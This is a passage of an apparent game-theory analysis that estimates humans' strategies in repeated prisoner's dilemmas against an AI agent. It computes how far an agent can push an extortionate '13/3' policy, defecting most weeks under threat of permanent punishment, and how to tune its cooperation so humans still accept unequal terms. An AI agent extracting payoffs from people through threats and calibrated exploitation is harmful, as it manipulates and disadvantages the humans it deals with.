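2. For each person and each candidate policy, count the choices that fit (m) and the choices that don't (n). If people make mistakes with probability ε, someone who follows that policy would produce this record with probability (1 − ε)^m × ε^n.
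3. Find the share of people following each policy, and the value of ε, that make all the records together most likely.
4. Value a new agent policy by calculating its payoff against each of these human policies and averaging the results, weighted by the shares.

Suppose someone cooperates twice and then defects three times, after the opponent defected in the second round. All five choices fit grim trigger, so with ε = 0.1 their probability under that policy is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Only two fit "always cooperate", so their probability under that policy is 0.9² × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0008. If the opponent had never defected, both policies would call for cooperation in every round, and we couldn't tell from the choices which one the person was following.

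This problem affects Anwar and Georgalos's estimates. Without chat, about 40% of people appeared to follow "always defect" and another 40% grim trigger. With chat before every round, 40% appeared to cooperate unconditionally with the model. But Anwar and Georgalos point out that in that group only about 16% of rounds came after a defection and so could be used to tell the policies apart. An agent that concluded it could exploit these people might find that they had cooperated only because the model almost never defected.

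Step 4 also assumes that people would keep the same policies if the agent changed its own. They might not, and habits from earlier interactions could also affect their choices. Testing the new policy on a small group first is safer.

An alternative is to estimate how the chance of cooperating rises with the amount the human gains by it. Duffy and colleagues propose a model of this kind, in which people perceive the gain imprecisely and partly rely on their experience of similar situations. In its simplest form, with the same parameters for everyone, it is

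chance of cooperating = Φ((gain from cooperating + bias)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how imprecisely people perceive the gain.

A curve fitted to a few observations can be badly wrong elsewhere. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, always cooperating earns 60 points more than always defecting when the chance of another round is 70%, and 40 points less when it is 10%. Fitting the formula to the students' opening choices in those two cases gives σ ≈ 49 and a bias of about −25. When the chance of another round is 40%, cooperating earns 15 points less, and the fitted formula predicts that 21% of students will open by cooperating, but more than half did.

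### How many refusals the 13/3 policy can withstand

Under the 13/3 policy, the agent defects in two weeks out of three and the human always cooperates, on pain of permanent defection. Suppose a share r of people refuse these terms, which leaves both sides with 1 a week. The agent then averages

(1 − r) × 13/3 + r × 1 = 13/3 − 10r/3

The agent could instead offer plain cooperation by committing to grim trigger, which gets it 3 if everyone accepts. The two policies are equally good when 13/3 − 10r/3 = 3, which gives r = 0.4, so the 13/3 policy stops being better once 40% of people refuse it. If a share s of people refuse plain cooperation, the agent gets 3 − 2s from it, and the threshold rises to 0.4 + 0.6s.

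Hilbe and colleagues' results give two very different estimates, depending on what counts as a refusal:

| What counts as refusing (last ten rounds) | Refuse extortion | Refuse generosity | 13/3 policy brings | Plain cooperation brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to cooperate at all | 33% | 3% | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| Defecting at least once | 86% | 37% | 1.47 | 2.26 |

The second row is more relevant to a policy that never forgives, because a single defection ends cooperation for good. An agent that used shorter punishments would fall somewhere between the two rows.

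The programs these students faced weren't trigger policies, so the comparison is only rough. It probably also makes the 13/3 policy look better than it is. A student who always cooperated could earn up to 1.91 a round against the strong extortionate program, whereas the human gets only 1 under the 13/3 policy, so someone who dislikes its terms can reject them without earning less.

The agent doesn't have to choose between these two extremes. If it cooperates in a share c of weeks, a human who accepts gets 3c and the agent gets 5 − 2c. Suppose the human accepts with probability Φ((3c − 1)/σ), which is the formula above without the bias. The agent's average is then:

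| How often the agent cooperates | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (the 13/3 policy) | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 3.52 | 3.07 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 3.65 | 3.21 | 2.84 |
| 70% | 3.56 | 3.25 | 2.84 |
| 100% (plain cooperation) | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.68 |

In all three cases, the agent does best by cooperating in roughly 60% to 70% of weeks, which gives the human about 2 a week. These values of σ are illustrative, and the formula leaves out any dislike of unequal terms. If people resent them as much as the German students seemed to, the agent would have to cooperate more often.
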